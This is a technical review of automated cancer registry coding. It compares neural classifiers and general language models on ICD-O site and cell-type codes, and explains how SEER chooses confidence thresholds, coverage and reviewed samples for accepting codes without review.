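HiSAN has a fixed list of words, so the name of a very rare tumour may reach it as "unknown". A transformer splits unfamiliar words into pieces. "Cholangiocarcinoma" might become "cholangio" and "carcinoma", and the second piece alone is informative. Chandrashekar, Lyngaas and colleagues (2024) pretrained the transformer in *Path-BigBird* by hiding words in pathology reports and training it to fill them in, then fine-tuned it on coded reports. Full self-attention compares every word piece with every other, so a report four times as long takes 16 times as many comparisons. Path-BigBird compares each piece with only some of the others, which makes long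 reports practical to process.

They compared Path-BigBird with HiSAN and with Clinical BigBird, a similar transformer pretrained on general hospital notes. The test used 394,351 reports on the most recently diagnosed tumours in each of the six registries, which is closer to real use than a random sample. The table gives F1 scores on a scale of 0 to 100. For Path-BigBird, it shows the version with the best macro-average on cell type.

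| Item | HiSAN, micro | Clinical BigBird, micro | Path-BigBird, micro | HiSAN, macro | Clinical BigBird, macro | Path-BigBird, macro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site | 92.8 | 93.3 | 92.9 | 69.8 | 71.3 | 70.4 |
| Subsite | 70.7 | 72.5 | 72.3 | 34.1 | 34.2 | 35.8 |
| Laterality | 92.1 | 92.8 | 92.6 | 53.8 | 56.7 | 56.5 |
| Cell type | 79.3 | 77.5 | 80.7 | 33.2 | 33.5 | 37.0 |
| Behaviour | 97.6 | 97.9 | 97.9 | 88.9 | 91.1 | 91.1 |

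The gains are small. On cell type, Path-BigBird coded about 5,700 more of the 394,351 reports correctly than HiSAN. Clinical BigBird's micro-average on cell type was lower than HiSAN's, although Chandrashekar and colleagues write that both transformers beat HiSAN on every task. The researchers trained HiSAN until it stopped improving but gave the transformers a fixed amount of fine-tuning, so more might have improved them.

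All three networks come close to the 93% to 95% rate at which registrars agree with a careful second coder on the organ, but they are well below the 85% to 89% rate for cell type. Some of that gap comes from the labels, because the researchers copied each tumour's codes onto all of its reports. The effect is clearest in breast cancer, where Path-BigBird's F1 was 99.3 for the organ, 67.2 for the upper-outer quadrant (C50.4) and 34.0 for breast with no quadrant given (C50.9). Many biopsy reports don't mention the quadrant given in their label.

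### PathLlama

Krawczuk, Gounley and colleagues at Oak Ridge and the National Cancer Institute replaced the specialist network with a general language model in *PathLlama* (2025). They started from Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, and trained it further to predict the next word piece in about 10 million SEER pathology reports and abstracts, plus some 500,000 hospital notes and radiology reports. They then fine-tuned it as a classifier on 80% of 4,052,951 coded reports from six registries. Like HiSAN, PathLlama chooses from fixed lists instead of writing out a code. Its lists contain 70 sites, 330 subsites, 677 cell types, seven values for laterality and four for behaviour.

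PathLlama's micro-averages were only slightly better than HiSAN's, but its macro-averages improved much more, particularly for subsite, laterality and cell type. The researchers also fine-tuned a version that had not been trained on the 10 million extra documents, and it did substantially worse than the full model on those three items. General language ability therefore helped with uncommon codes, and training on millions of pathology reports helped further.

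Replacing HiSAN with such a model wouldn't change the number of correctly coded reports much. It would mostly give registrars better suggestions for uncommon cancers, which they have to confirm anyway.

Two features of the test may inflate PathLlama's scores. The researchers split their reports at random, so the test reports come from the same years as the training reports, and the scores aren't comparable with Path-BigBird's. A registry that wants to reuse the model should also check whether the 10 million pretraining documents included abstracts of the tumours in the test. Abstracts state the registrar's conclusions, so a model pretrained on them may have memorized some of the answers.

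### Adding hospital and death records

Pathology reports alone can't settle every code, and some patients have no report. *Natural Language Clinical Pathways for Automated Coding of Topography and Morphology* (2026) describes a network trained on other records from the Milan area's health agency. Despite the title, its input is coded events rather than prose. Each patient's input lists up to 16 events from the 180 days before and after diagnosis, in date order. An invented example is a 62-year-old woman with a hospital diagnosis of breast cancer, then breast surgery, a laboratory code for ductal carcinoma of the breast, radiotherapy and hormone therapy. The events can also include cancer drugs and the cause of death.

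The network processes these events in order and predicts the three-character site and the full morphology code. The researchers trained it on 80% of 34,168 cancers from 2017 and 2018 and tested it on the rest.

| Cancer | Site correct | Morphology correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 89% | 59% | 56% |
| Breast | 98.5% | not given | 73% |
| Lung | 94% | 58% | 56% |
| Prostate | 98% | 55% | 55% |
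| Bile duct | 52% | 61% | 43% |

The morphology result is poor, probably because only 56% of the patients had a morphology code from a laboratory. For the others, the network had to infer the cell type from treatments and hospital diagnoses, which seldom determine it. The prostate figure is harder to explain. Nearly all prostate cancers are adenocarcinomas, so a network that always gave the same code should do better than 55%, unless Milan's registrars had recorded the disease under several codes.

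A simple lookup table did much worse. It assigned codes only when a patient's sequence of events exactly matched one in the training data, and found no match for 26% of patients. Accepting only the network's more confident answers raised accuracy but meant it coded few cases. At probabilities above 75%, the network coded 29% of cases, about 82% of them correctly. Above 90%, it coded 7%, just over 90% of them correctly.

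Hospital and death records may still be useful for coding the tumour site, and for patients whose tissue report never reached the registry. They can't help much with an early count, because the network's inputs include treatment and deaths up to six months after diagnosis.

The Milan paper's introduction also states that the Dutch registry cut coding time by 30% to 40% and that the English registry automatically codes 80% to 90% of reports on the most common cancers. It cites three works for these figures, on early reporting of US cancer data and on automated data extraction. None comes from the English registry, so neither figure is a sound basis for a registry's planning.

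### Rare codes, new codes and old mistakes

Path-BigBird scored an F1 of zero on 227 of its 626 cell types. Each of these had at most six reports in the test set, and some may have had none, in which case the zero doesn't show that the network failed. Together they account for at most 1,362 of the 394,351 test reports, or about 0.3%, so they hardly affect the micro-average.

Accuracy doesn't depend only on the number of examples. Cancers of the placenta had 19 test reports and an F1 of 68.8, while ill-defined cancers of the mouth and throat had 90 and an F1 of 18.4. Placental cancer has its own vocabulary. Registrars use the ill-defined code for tumours they can't place more exactly, so the reports probably mention several nearby sites that have their own codes.

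New codes are a harder limit, because a classifier can assign only the codes that occurred in its training archive. It will give a tumour with a newer code the nearest old one, possibly with high confidence. Introducing a new histology standard into US cancer surveillance takes about 24 months, according to the College of American Pathologists' *To Public Health and Back*. A registry can use that time to search its old reports for the new term and have registrars recode the matching reports as training examples. Until the classifier is retrained, a simple rule can send any report containing the term to a registrar. Moving to the fourth edition of ICD-O would mean replacing the whole list of cell types.

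Codes also fall out of use. Code 8523, for ductal carcinoma mixed with other types, made up 1.9% of the reports in Path-BigBird's training data but only 0.1% of the more recent reports used to test it. Breast cancer doesn't change that fast, so registrars had probably begun to follow different rules for mixed tumours. A classifier that kept assigning the code at the old rate would have given it to about 7,500 test reports, but only 423 had it.

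A classifier also learns registrars' mistakes. Random mistakes do limited harm, because for each miscoded ductal cancer there are many similar reports with the right code. But if most registrars share a mistaken habit, the classifier will learn it, as Kentucky's screening model did.

Once a classifier has coded part of the archive, the archive also contains the classifier's mistakes. In the SEER workflow that Metzner and colleagues describe, specialists review about 10% of the automatically coded reports, so most of the accepted codes enter the archive unchecked. If a registry retrains on those codes, the new classifier may learn the old one's errors. The database therefore needs a field that records whether a person confirmed each code, so the registry can leave unconfirmed codes out of training.

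## Coding with general language models

Unlike a trained classifier, a general language model needs no archive of coded reports. Staff describe the task in ordinary words, add the report and ask for the codes. They can introduce a new code by editing the instructions.

Coding is difficult for a general language model because it writes out its answer instead of choosing it from a list, and its training data may have included little of ICD-O. Developers can supply the missing information in several ways. An invented report might describe an invasive lobular carcinoma found by core needle biopsy at 12 o'clock in the right breast. The cell type is coded 8520/3, and the site is coded C50.8 under the SEER rule for a tumour on the line between two quadrants.

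### A bare prompt

The simplest design is to send the model the report and ask for the ICD-O codes. The model might return C50.211, which is the code for the upper-inner quadrant of the right breast in the US version of ICD-10, not in ICD-O. It might give 8520/3, a morphology code, as the site. Or it might code a tumor at 12 o'clock as C50.9, breast with no quadrant specified, because nothing in the report connects 12 o'clock with C50.8.

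*Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* tested eight open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Researchers at Mainz University Medical Center asked the models for the ICD-O site code of 2,024 short German diagnoses. Between 0.5% and 43% of the answers were unusable, depending on the model. Most of these were cell-type codes or invented mixtures of site and cell-type codes. Of the usable answers, 5% to 21% were exactly right.

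### The coding manual in the prompt

A registry can put its coding rules and its list of permitted codes in the prompt. The model can then apply rules it has not learned, such as the one for breast tumours at 12 o'clock. This removes errors caused by not knowing the registry's conventions.

Wang, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Using Large Language Models for Efficient Cancer Registry Coding*, measured how much the rules matter. They used the records of 342 lung cancer patients at a hospital in southern Taiwan and asked Mistral-7B, a small open model, for eight items: site, side, cell type, behaviour, grade and the three parts of the stage. Each patient had about 15 reports on average. The software cut them into short passages, found the three closest to each question and sent only those to the model.

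| Prompt | Mean F1 over the eight items |
|---|---|
| Task and answer format only | 0.000 |
| Coding rules and permitted codes added | 0.609 |
| Related items, such as site and side, asked together | 0.637 |
| Step-by-step instructions added | 0.824 |

Wang and colleagues conclude from the score of zero that off-the-shelf models lack practical knowledge of registry coding. This is probably too harsh, because the text they removed included the lists of permitted codes, so the model had no indication that the registry records the left side as 2.

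The last step brought a large gain because it specified which documents the model should use. For grade, the final prompt has the model first select the pathology reports that involve surgery and then code only from those, since it could otherwise read a grade correctly from the wrong report.

Llama 3 8B, another small open model, averaged 0.88 with the same design. An earlier system that combined hand-written rules with a trained network averaged 0.92. The language model did better on site (0.94 against 0.88), though it had only seven lung codes to choose from, and worse on cell type (0.83 against 0.87).

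Whole manuals are too long to send with every question, so software can retrieve only the relevant passages. In *CRISS*, Seth, Beheshti and colleagues (2026) built such a system for the Missouri Cancer Registry, though it answers registrars' questions and does not code reports. It splits the manuals into passages of 1,500 characters, retrieves about six for each question and gives priority to the most recent guidance. Its answers scored around 0.6 for how well sources supported them, against less than 0.3 for GPT and Gemini models that searched the web, but this measure favours a system built to cite manuals. Seth and colleagues used other language models instead of registrars to judge the answers, so their results don't establish how often the advice was correct.

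### A short list of candidate codes

In another design, software first compares the report's wording with every entry in the code catalogue and passes the closest matches to the model. For the invented report, these would probably include 8520/3 (lobular carcinoma), 8520/2 (the in situ form) and 8522/3 (mixed ductal and lobular carcinoma). The model then chooses a description instead of recalling a number.

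The search does not help with "12 o'clock", which appears in no catalogue entry. It may also fail if the pathologist writes "ILC" for invasive lobular carcinoma.

Nascimento, Tedardi and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Lexical–Semantic AI Architecture for Automated Cancer Registry Coding*, tested this design on tumour diagnoses in dogs. São Paulo's animal cancer registry codes these tumours with a veterinary adaptation of ICD-O, which the researchers turned into a catalogue of 971 entries. For each diagnosis, they gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, the 10, 20 or 30 closest entries, and it could choose one or decline.

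Of 190 diagnoses specific enough to code, the closest entry found by the search was correct for 44%. The closest 30 entries included the correct code for 89.5%, and the model's final answer was correct for 85.8%. When the correct code was on the list, the model picked it 95% of the time, so most errors came from the search. Nascimento and colleagues chose to use 30 candidates based on the same 190 diagnoses, which probably makes the result slightly too high.

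In another test, each request included the whole catalogue along with the diagnosis. More than half of these requests failed because they exceeded the provider's usage limits. Of the 84 codable diagnoses that got through, the model coded 42 (50%) correctly.

The model also guessed more often when it had a longer list of candidates. Another 21 diagnoses, such as "tumour" or "neoplasia", were too vague to code, so the correct response was to decline. The model assigned codes to 11 of them when it had 10 candidates and to 13 when it had 30.

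### Output limited to valid codes

A language model produces text one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Constrained decoding sets the probability to zero for any token that would break the required format. After "C50.", for example, the software allows only the digits 0 to 6, 8 and 9, because C50.7 does not exist. The model therefore cannot answer C50.211 or put a cell-type code in the site field. The PathLlama classifier that Krawczuk and colleagues built also produces only valid codes, because it chooses from fixed lists.

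Restricting a model's output to valid codes doesn't stop it from confusing C50.9 with C50.8, since both are valid. The restriction can also lead to more guessing, because if the permitted answers don't include "cannot be determined", the model has to assign a code to every report, however vague.

In *Digital Registrar*, Chow, Chang and colleagues (2026) used constrained decoding at a hospital in Taiwan. Their software checks whether a report describes a cancer operation and which of ten organs it concerns, then fills in a form for that organ. The forms follow the College of American Pathologists' reporting checklists. Most fields accept only a number, a yes or no, or a value from a fixed list.

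Chow and colleagues tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b without extra training. It matched the reference answers on 92.0% of fields in the hospital's own reports. On 242 reports from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a US research collection, it matched 77.5%, or 88.0% after the researchers left out items that the older reports don't cover. Pathologists wrote the reference answers after seeing the model's suggestions, which could have biased the answers. For 196 reports they also worked without suggestions, and their agreement hardly changed.

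The forms record checklist items such as tumour stage and lymph node counts, so the 92.0% figure doesn't measure ICD-O coding. The software also screens out biopsies, which an early count would depend on.

### Training on the code catalogue

Fine-tuning changes a model by training it further. The Mainz researchers trained the eight models on 518,116 question-and-answer pairs that they made from Germany's public catalogues. Most of the questions were about which code fits a catalogue description or whether the description names a tumour. The training used no patient data, so the researchers could publish the resulting models.

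The table gives results for three of the eight on ICD-O site, with unusable answers counted as wrong.

| Model | Unusable, before | Unusable, after | Exact code, before | Exact code, after | First three characters, before | First three characters, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43% | 1% | 8% | 27% | 24% | 59% |
| Qwen3-32B | 22% | 0.4% | 16% | 26% | 56% | 58% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.5% | 0.1% | 21% | 40% | 68% | 67% |

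Fine-tuning nearly eliminated malformed codes, but constrained decoding could have done that without any training. The more valuable gain, in exact codes, was modest. Only 2.6% of the training questions asked for an ICD-O site. Far more asked for ICD-10 codes, on which Llama 3.3 70B's score rose from 24% to 58%. A catalogue also doesn't include the 12 o'clock rule, so a registry would still need the manual.

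Three of the models could also write out their reasoning before answering, which made them more than 100 times slower and no better at giving exact codes. Step-by-step instructions helped a great deal in the Taiwanese study, but those instructions specified which of many documents to trust. A one-line diagnosis leaves nothing to sort through, and longer reasoning can't supply a code number that the model never learned.

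### Exact codes at a German hospital

Arzideh, Hosch and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Tumor International Classification of Diseases Coding of Real-World Pathology Reports*, ran a much larger test of both ICD-O codes. They used 21,364 pathology reports, dated 2013 to 2025, on 10,823 patients of a large German hospital. They ran five models on the hospital's private systems: Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-235B, Gemma-3-12B and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama. The table shows the best micro-average F1 for each task.

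| Task | Exact code | First three characters |
|---|---|---|
| Site | 71.6% (Qwen3-235B) | 84.6% (Llama-3.3-70B) |
| Cell type | 34.7% (DeepSeek, 70B) | 77.8% (DeepSeek, 70B) |

The first three characters of a cell-type code identify a family of tumours. For example, 807 covers squamous cell carcinomas, with 8070 as the general code and 8071 for the keratinising form. The best model therefore found the right family for nearly four reports in five, but the exact code for fewer than half of those.

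Cell type is harder than site for language models to code, partly because there are more codes to choose from. The German catalogue has 1,145 for cell type and 400 for site. Many cell-type codes also have names that differ by a single word, and choosing between them depends on the registry's rules on mixed tumours and on which word takes precedence. Registrars also find cell type harder to code than site.

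That doesn't account for a score as low as 34.7%. The general models roughly matched the Path-BigBird classifier on exact site but fell 46 points behind it on cell type, though the tests are too different for a close comparison. The models probably identify the diagnosis but fail to produce its code. Site codes look much like ICD-10 codes, which appear in a great deal of text, while few people outside pathology and cancer registration use cell-type codes. If so, a list of candidate codes should help a lot, since a model that already finds the right family would only have to choose within it. Arzideh and colleagues tested only prompts.

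Arzideh and colleagues also found macro-averages far below the micro-averages, so the models did much worse on rare cancers than the scores in the table suggest. They consider the models useful as support for expert coders but not ready to code unsupervised.

### Whole patient records in North Carolina

In *Large language models for cancer registry abstraction*, Fuchs, Satusky and colleagues (2026) gave language models something close to the whole record that a hospital registrar works from. The study included 5,939 patients with breast, lung, prostate, liver, colon, uterine or ovarian cancer at UNC Health, a hospital system in North Carolina. The median patient had 39 relevant reports, about 36,000 tokens of text. The prompt contained the national data dictionary's definitions and permitted values, plus instructions from the SEER manual.

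Fuchs and colleagues used five models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-OSS-20B, Gemma 12B and Llama 3.1 8B) to extract eight items, which did not include cell type. They compared the models' answers with the hospital registry's records.

| Item | Best models |
|---|---|
| Side, grade, summary stage | F1 about 0.8 |
| Site, lymph nodes examined, lymph nodes positive | F1 about 0.77 on average |
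| Dates of diagnosis and first treatment, exact | about 55% correct |
| The same dates, within 30 days | about 85% correct |

Accuracy was low for dates, probably because they often appear in a report's header data and not in its text. An error of a few days hardly matters for annual statistics, but about 15% of the dates were more than a month out. If those errors averaged two months, about 2.5% of all cases would be assigned to the wrong calendar year. Some would move forward and some back, so the annual totals would change by less than that.

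The study design made the task easier than live registry work. Fuchs and colleagues chose patients with no earlier cancer in the registry whose diagnosis and first treatment took place in the same system, so their records should be complete. They also selected reports from 60 days before to 365 days after the registry's diagnosis date, which would still have to be found in live use.

The models also gave some answers that were not valid codes. The two smallest often returned a variation on a code's definition instead of the code. The larger models' invalid answers mostly contained no code, often with an explanation that the record lacked the information. Fuchs and colleagues wrote rules to repair common mistakes, such as a site code missing its decimal point, and counted the remaining invalid answers as errors.

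The researchers asked each model to reply through a tool call, a structured message that other software can read directly. GPT-OSS-120B failed about one call in four and GPT-OSS-20B about one in twelve. According to a leaked piece of GPT-OSS-20B's hidden instructions, the model had no access to tools, which probably explains the failures. For GPT-OSS-120B, the researchers had to ask for the answers at the end of an ordinary reply and extract them with pattern matching. A registry that tested only a model's accuracy would not find this kind of fault until it tried to connect the model to its database.

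### Language models and ontology software

Before general language models, the main alternative to a trained classifier was software that looks up words in an ontology, a structured dictionary of medical concepts, and applies rules to what it finds. *Automated Extraction of Cancer Registry Data from Pathology Reports* (McPhaul, Kreimeyer and colleagues, 2026) compared DeepPhe, an open-source system of this kind, with Brim Analytics, a commercial platform, at Johns Hopkins Hospital. In the study, Brim ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini with written instructions for each item.

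On 330 reports of pancreatic cancer, Brim averaged 96.7% across seven items. McPhaul and colleagues ran DeepPhe only on stage.

| Pancreatic reports | Brim (language model) | DeepPhe (ontology) |
|---|---|---|
| Extent of the main tumour (T stage) correct | 96.4% | 83.6% |
| Lymph node stage (N stage) correct | 95.8% | 96.4% |
| Errors on free-text reports | 4.6% | 21.4% |
| Errors on checklist-style reports | 1.1% | 3.3% |

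The two were about equal on lymph nodes, where pathologists tend to use standard wording. DeepPhe did poorly on free text, and only 51% of the cases it flagged for distant spread were correct.

Brim had an advantage because McPhaul and colleagues refined its instructions on 150 other pancreatic reports but left DeepPhe at its default settings. The refinement raised Brim's mean accuracy on those reports from 85.9% to 92.1%, partly by adding synonyms such as "cephalic portion" for the head of the pancreas. On 34 breast cancer reports, without further refinement, Brim still identified the T stage correctly every time, compared with 70.6% for DeepPhe. But its accuracy at naming the cancer type fell from 90.6% to 82.4%. Instructions written for one organ don't always work as well for another, which matters because a registry has to cover all organs.

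### How much of the error is the model's

The scores in these studies run from 34.7% to over 95%, and the source of the reference answers may explain part of the spread. The Taiwanese pathologists and the Johns Hopkins abstractors based their reference answers on the same reports the models read, and the models scored above 90%. In North Carolina, where the best scores were around 0.8, the reference was the registry's finished record, which may draw on documents outside the five types the models received. The studies also coded different items, so the comparison is only suggestive.

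The Mainz researchers sampled 100 diagnoses and found that only 65 contained enough detail for the exact ICD-O site, and 91 enough for the first three characters. The best model in the table above got 40% exactly right. Even if all its correct answers came from the 65, it failed on 25 diagnoses that a person could have coded from the text. In this test, missing information therefore accounts for at most 35 points of the 60-point shortfall, and the model for at least 25. Both figures are rough because the sample was small.

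Disagreement between people might be another explanation, particularly for dates. In *Can open source large language models be used for tumor documentation* (Lenz, Ustjanzew and colleagues, 2025), four annotators marked up German urology notes, and their agreement on the date of diagnosis was 0.84, where 1 is perfect. Phrases such as "history of prostatectomy for prostate cancer 2008" left it unclear whether 2008 was the year of the diagnosis or the operation.

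Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026) studied heart procedures in *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*. Two certified abstractors independently answered a cardiac registry's questions about 25 patients, 4,214 answers in all, and agreed about 98% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with Claude Haiku 3.5 for the simpler questions, exactly matched their final answer 87% of the time. Accuracy was 62% on questions about the timing of events and 20% on the date and time of arrival.

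People disagreed on 2% of answers, which can't explain an 80% error rate unless nearly all the disagreements fell on a few questions. Matheson and colleagues did not record agreement for each question, so they can't rule that out. They think the model struggled because triage notes, nursing records and bills give different times that have to be reconciled. Registrars face the same task with cancer dates.

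Better models should make fewer errors in recalling codes and reading long records, but they can't supply details missing from the record, such as a tumor's quadrant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the strongest model in any of these tests of cancer coding, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released much stronger ones. There appears to be no published test of registry coding with models from late 2026 yet. The September 2026 Missouri study is the closest in date, but it tested answers to registrars' questions rather than coding. The 34.7% figure for cell type is therefore a poor guide to how a current model would perform, and a registry would have to run its own test to find out.

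### Models on a registry's own machines

Most of these studies used open models, which anyone can download and run on a private computer. The main reason is privacy, because pathology reports and doctors' notes describe identifiable patients, and some countries restrict where these records can be sent.

Lenz and colleagues explain that Germany's data protection rules bar hospitals from uploading patient data to cloud models in routine care. Removing every identifying detail would make uploading legal for research, but would take too much work for daily use. Each German state has its own clinical cancer registry, except Berlin and Brandenburg, which share one. By law the registries may pass only certain de-identified data to a central authority, so that no single place holds everyone's sensitive records. Sending the notes to one US company would undermine that arrangement.

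US rules leave more room for cloud-hosted models. The cardiac study ran its Claude models inside a hospital's secure cloud environment, and Johns Hopkins used a cloud-hosted platform. Cost can still be a reason to choose an open model. In North Carolina's computing environment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about 45 times as expensive as the other models, while GPT-OSS-120B was often nearly as accurate overall and was more accurate on tumour side and stage.

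A registry could run these systems on a single graphics card. Digital Registrar needs a card with 48 GB of memory and takes 40 to 70 seconds per report. At that speed, processing British Columbia's 90,000 reportable reports a year would take 1,000 to 1,750 hours, or six to ten weeks of continuous use. The Taiwanese lung cancer system ran on a 24 GB consumer card, using compressed versions of its models.

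The drawback is a smaller choice of models. The Mainz researchers' server, with three graphics cards, could not run the largest open models at a reasonable speed. It isn't clear how much accuracy is lost by using smaller ones. On the 149 urology excerpts, models with 7 to 12 billion parameters did as well as larger ones. On the 2,024 diagnoses, the 70-billion-parameter model was clearly the best at exact codes, even after fine-tuning had narrowed the gap.

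A registry that runs its own model can also decide when the model changes. A cloud provider can retire or replace a version on its own schedule, and each replacement could shift the registry's counts, as a switch from staff to software can. With an open model, the registry can keep the old files and run both versions on the same reports before it switches.

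## Choosing which codes to accept without review

None of the classifiers or language models described so far codes every report as well as a registrar, particularly for cell type. A registry can still use one if it accepts only the codes that the software scores highest and has people code the other reports. SEER has worked this way since 2021. A registry that does this must choose a minimum score and find out how often the accepted codes are wrong.

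### Coverage and accepted-code accuracy

Coverage is the share of reports whose codes the registry accepts without review. Accepted-code accuracy is the share of those reports that have the right codes.

coverage = accepted reports / all reports

accepted-code accuracy = accepted reports with the right codes / accepted reports

Together they determine how much work is left for people and how many errors get through:

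reports for people = all reports × (1 − coverage)

accepted errors = all reports × coverage × (1 − accepted-code accuracy)

The registry controls accuracy and coverage through the confidence threshold, the score above which it accepts a code. A higher threshold usually raises accuracy and lowers coverage. Hengartner, Cuellar and colleagues (2018), in *CAT*, measured this on 22,571 Louisiana pathology reports, using a classifier that chose among 139 primary sites. The last two columns scale their results to a registry with 100,000 reports.

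| Reports accepted | Site correct | Accepted errors | Reports for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 75.4% | 24,600 | 0 |
| The highest-scoring half | 95% | 2,500 | 50,000 |
| The highest-scoring fifth | 99% | 200 | 80,000 |

Hengartner and colleagues estimate that manual coding is about 95% accurate, so a classifier that gets a quarter of its answers wrong overall could still code half the reports about as well as people do. This applies only to coding the tumor site, which is easier than coding cell type.

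The average accuracy can make a lower threshold look safer than it is. Accepting half of the reports instead of a fifth adds 30,000 reports and 2,300 errors, so the added reports are only about 92% accurate, although the average for all accepted reports is still 95%. The half with the lowest scores is about 56% accurate. A registry considering a lower threshold should look at the accuracy of the reports it would add.

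### SEER's production coder

SEER's coder comes from MOSSAIC, a joint project of the National Cancer Institute and the US Department of Energy. The coder uses the HiSAN network to predict organ, subsite, cell type, behaviour and side. According to SEER's *NCI-DOE Tools* (2023), a set of workshop slides, Georgia, Utah and Louisiana began using it between May and August 2021. It then became the default way to process pathology reports in the software that SEER registries share. By September 2024, 22 registries had it, four of them outside SEER, according to Hanson (2024) in *AI in Medicine*.

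Coverage has risen slowly. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *New algorithm classifies US cancer reports 18× faster than traditional methods* put it at 17.5% in February 2023. National Cancer Institute slides from March 2024 give 23% to 27%, with a goal of 50% by the end of that year. Hanson's slides from September 2024 give 23% to 27% in one place and about 32% in another, both well short of the goal.

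Much of the rise probably came from switching from the report-level version, which reads each report alone, to the case-level version, which also uses the other reports on the same tumour. The Oak Ridge article describes the case-level version, but SEER's slides from the same month say that registries were still running the report-level version and expected the newer one to code more reports. The 17.5% therefore probably came from the report-level version. By September 2024, the coder was using case-level context.

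Oak Ridge describes the 17.5% as the share of reports coded at a "confidence threshold of 97%". According to *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (2025), which describes a related network built for SEER, the National Cancer Institute requires an accuracy above 97% before registries can use a model. The 97% is therefore more likely a target for the accuracy of accepted codes, which the developers adjust the model to meet, than a confidence score of 0.97.

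### From prediction to registry record

For each report, the coder returns six yes-or-no flags, one for the whole report and one for each field. The manual for the shared software, which SEER updated in December 2025, gives these rules:

1. If the report-wide flag is true, the software fills in the site, cell type, behaviour and side.
2. If the report-wide flag is false but the flags for site, cell type, behaviour and side are all true, the software also fills them in, except for a random sample that it sends to a person. In the 2023 slides, the sample was 10%.
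3. If any of those four flags is false, a person codes the report.

The random sample comes only from the second group and excludes reports with the report-wide flag, so this check will miss errors the network makes with high confidence.

The software can also accept a report when the network is confident about the organ but not the subsite. It then adds a 9 to the organ code, so a breast cancer with no clear quadrant becomes C50.9. A registry that starts using the software may therefore see more tumours with an unspecified subsite, at least until a hospital abstract supplies the missing detail. For seven organ codes, including C22 (liver and bile ducts), ICD-O has no code ending in 9, so the software sends the report to a person instead. Registries can also choose to have particular pairs of site and cell type always sent to a person.

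The software first applies the registry's rules to the accepted codes for site, cell type and behaviour to decide whether the case is reportable. If the network gives an invasive tumour the behaviour digit for a benign one, the rules may reject the report, and the registry misses the case. The software then compares reportable cases with those already on file, using site, cell type, side and dates. A report coded to the wrong organ may match none of them and look like a new cancer.

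For the reports that people code, the software displays up to three predictions per field, each with a score. The manual warns that the score "does not indicate probability". It shows only that the network ranked the first code above the second, and all three may be wrong. *NCI-DOE Collaboration, MOSSAIC project*, an entry in the US health department's inventory of AI systems, also calls it a relative confidence score.

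### One field at 98%, or all five

The 2024 slides put the coder's accuracy at over 98% "across all data elements". That could mean that each field is right in 98% of accepted reports, or that all five are right together in 98% of them. If only the first is true and errors in the five fields are independent, the share of reports with every field right is

0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90

If errors were independent, about one accepted report in ten would then contain a mistake. In practice errors overlap, since a wrong organ nearly always means a wrong subsite too, so between 90% and 98% of accepted reports would be fully correct.

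For reports with the report-wide flag, the SEER manual gives accuracy above 97% for each field and also above 97% for all fields combined. The combined figure must be the share of reports with every field right, because the average of five numbers above 97% is always above 97% and there would be no reason to give it separately. The 98% in the slides very probably has the same meaning, though the slides don't define it.

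The manual gives no combined figure for reports that the software accepts on the field flags alone, saying only that the algorithm is "not quite as confident" about them. The 2025 study of the related network set a target of 97% for each task separately, which could leave as few as 85% of accepted reports fully correct. A registry should therefore ask any supplier what share of accepted reports have no error in any field.

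For a registry that receives 100,000 reports, 27% coverage at 98% accuracy gives:

- 27,000 reports accepted
- 540 accepted reports with at least one error
- 73,000 reports for people to code

If the 98% applied to each field separately and the errors were independent, about 2,600 accepted reports would contain an error instead of 540.

The 540 errors are few compared with the number staff would make. In the Scottish audit, a recheck changed the organ in 5.4% of cases, and at that rate staff would miscode the organ in about 3,900 of the other 73,000 reports. But one network's errors are less likely to cancel out than those of staff.

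### How much time it saves

Published estimates of the time saved differ. In February 2023, when the software coded 17.5% of reports without review, Oak Ridge estimated that it saved 46,000 person-hours a year. In March 2024, the National Cancer Institute estimated about 14,000, although the software was coding a larger share of reports and more registries were using it.

The lower figure fits the other published numbers better. According to For The Record, the 12 registries that used the coder in 2023 handled more than four million pathology reports a year. Cancer History Project's *Celebrating 50 years of SEER* gives about 65 seconds per report, apparently the time a person needs. Accepting 17.5% of four million reports without review would save about 12,600 hours (700,000 × 65 seconds). Saving 46,000 hours would require accepting about 2.5 million reports. The higher estimate may include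 the time registrars save by using suggested codes.

Even 14,000 hours may be too high, depending on which reports the total includes. Hanson's slide equates 32% coverage with about 270,000 reports, which implies a total of roughly 840,000. That total is close to the number of new cancers SEER registers each year and far below four million. At 65 seconds each, 270,000 reports would save only about 4,900 hours. A registry that compares its own coverage with SEER's should first find out whether SEER's percentage is of all incoming reports or a smaller group.

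In the 100,000-report example, accepting 27,000 reports saves about 490 hours, or a quarter of a full-time post. SEER covered about 30% of US cancer cases in 2018, and Hengartner and colleagues calculated that extending it to the whole country with the same staff would mean leaving at most 30% of reports to people. Accepting 27% of reports without review would let the same staff handle about 1.4 times as many reports, and probably fewer, because the reports left to them are the hard ones.

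### Setting the threshold

The most direct way to set a threshold is to run the software on a few thousand reports that registrars have coded individually, and sort the reports by score, highest first. Staff then work down the list until the accuracy across the reports covered so far drops to the target. The score at that point becomes the threshold.

The error rate measured on test reports is an estimate, and it is less certain when there are fewer reports. If 20 of 1,000 test reports above the threshold are wrong, the measured error rate is 2%, but the true rate could be as high as about 2.9%. If four of 200 are wrong, the measured rate is also 2%, but the true rate could be as high as about 4.5%.

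**Calibration.** A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 90% of the codes it gives a 90% probability are correct. Neural networks are often overconfident. A common correction divides the network's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. In the earlier example, raw scores of 3.1, 2.0 and 0.4 gave C50.4 a probability of 71%, C50.9 24% and C50.2 5%. Divided by 2, the same scores give 54%, 31% and 14%. The registry chooses the constant that makes the probabilities fit its own test reports.

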